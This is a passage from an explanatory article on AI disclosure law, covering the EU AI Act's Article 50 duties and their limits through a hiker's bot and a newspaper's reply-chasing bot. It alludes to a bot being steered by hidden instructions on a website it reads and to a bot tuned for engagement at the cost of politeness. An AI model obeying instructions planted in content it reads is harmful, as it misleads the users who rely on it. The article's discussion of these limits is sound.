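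Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act applies even without such a motive. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark generated content in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI to publish text informing the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI was used, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments in July 2026 changed parts of its timetable.

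Both laws have the same limit as the platforms' labels, because the hiking volunteer cannot disclose an instruction he has never seen. But he could disclose which websites his bot reads, so that a suspicious hiker could check the tour company's page. The newspaper could also tell its readers that it adjusts its bot every night to attract more replies. Some readers might then guess how this would affect how polite the bot is before the editors noticed.
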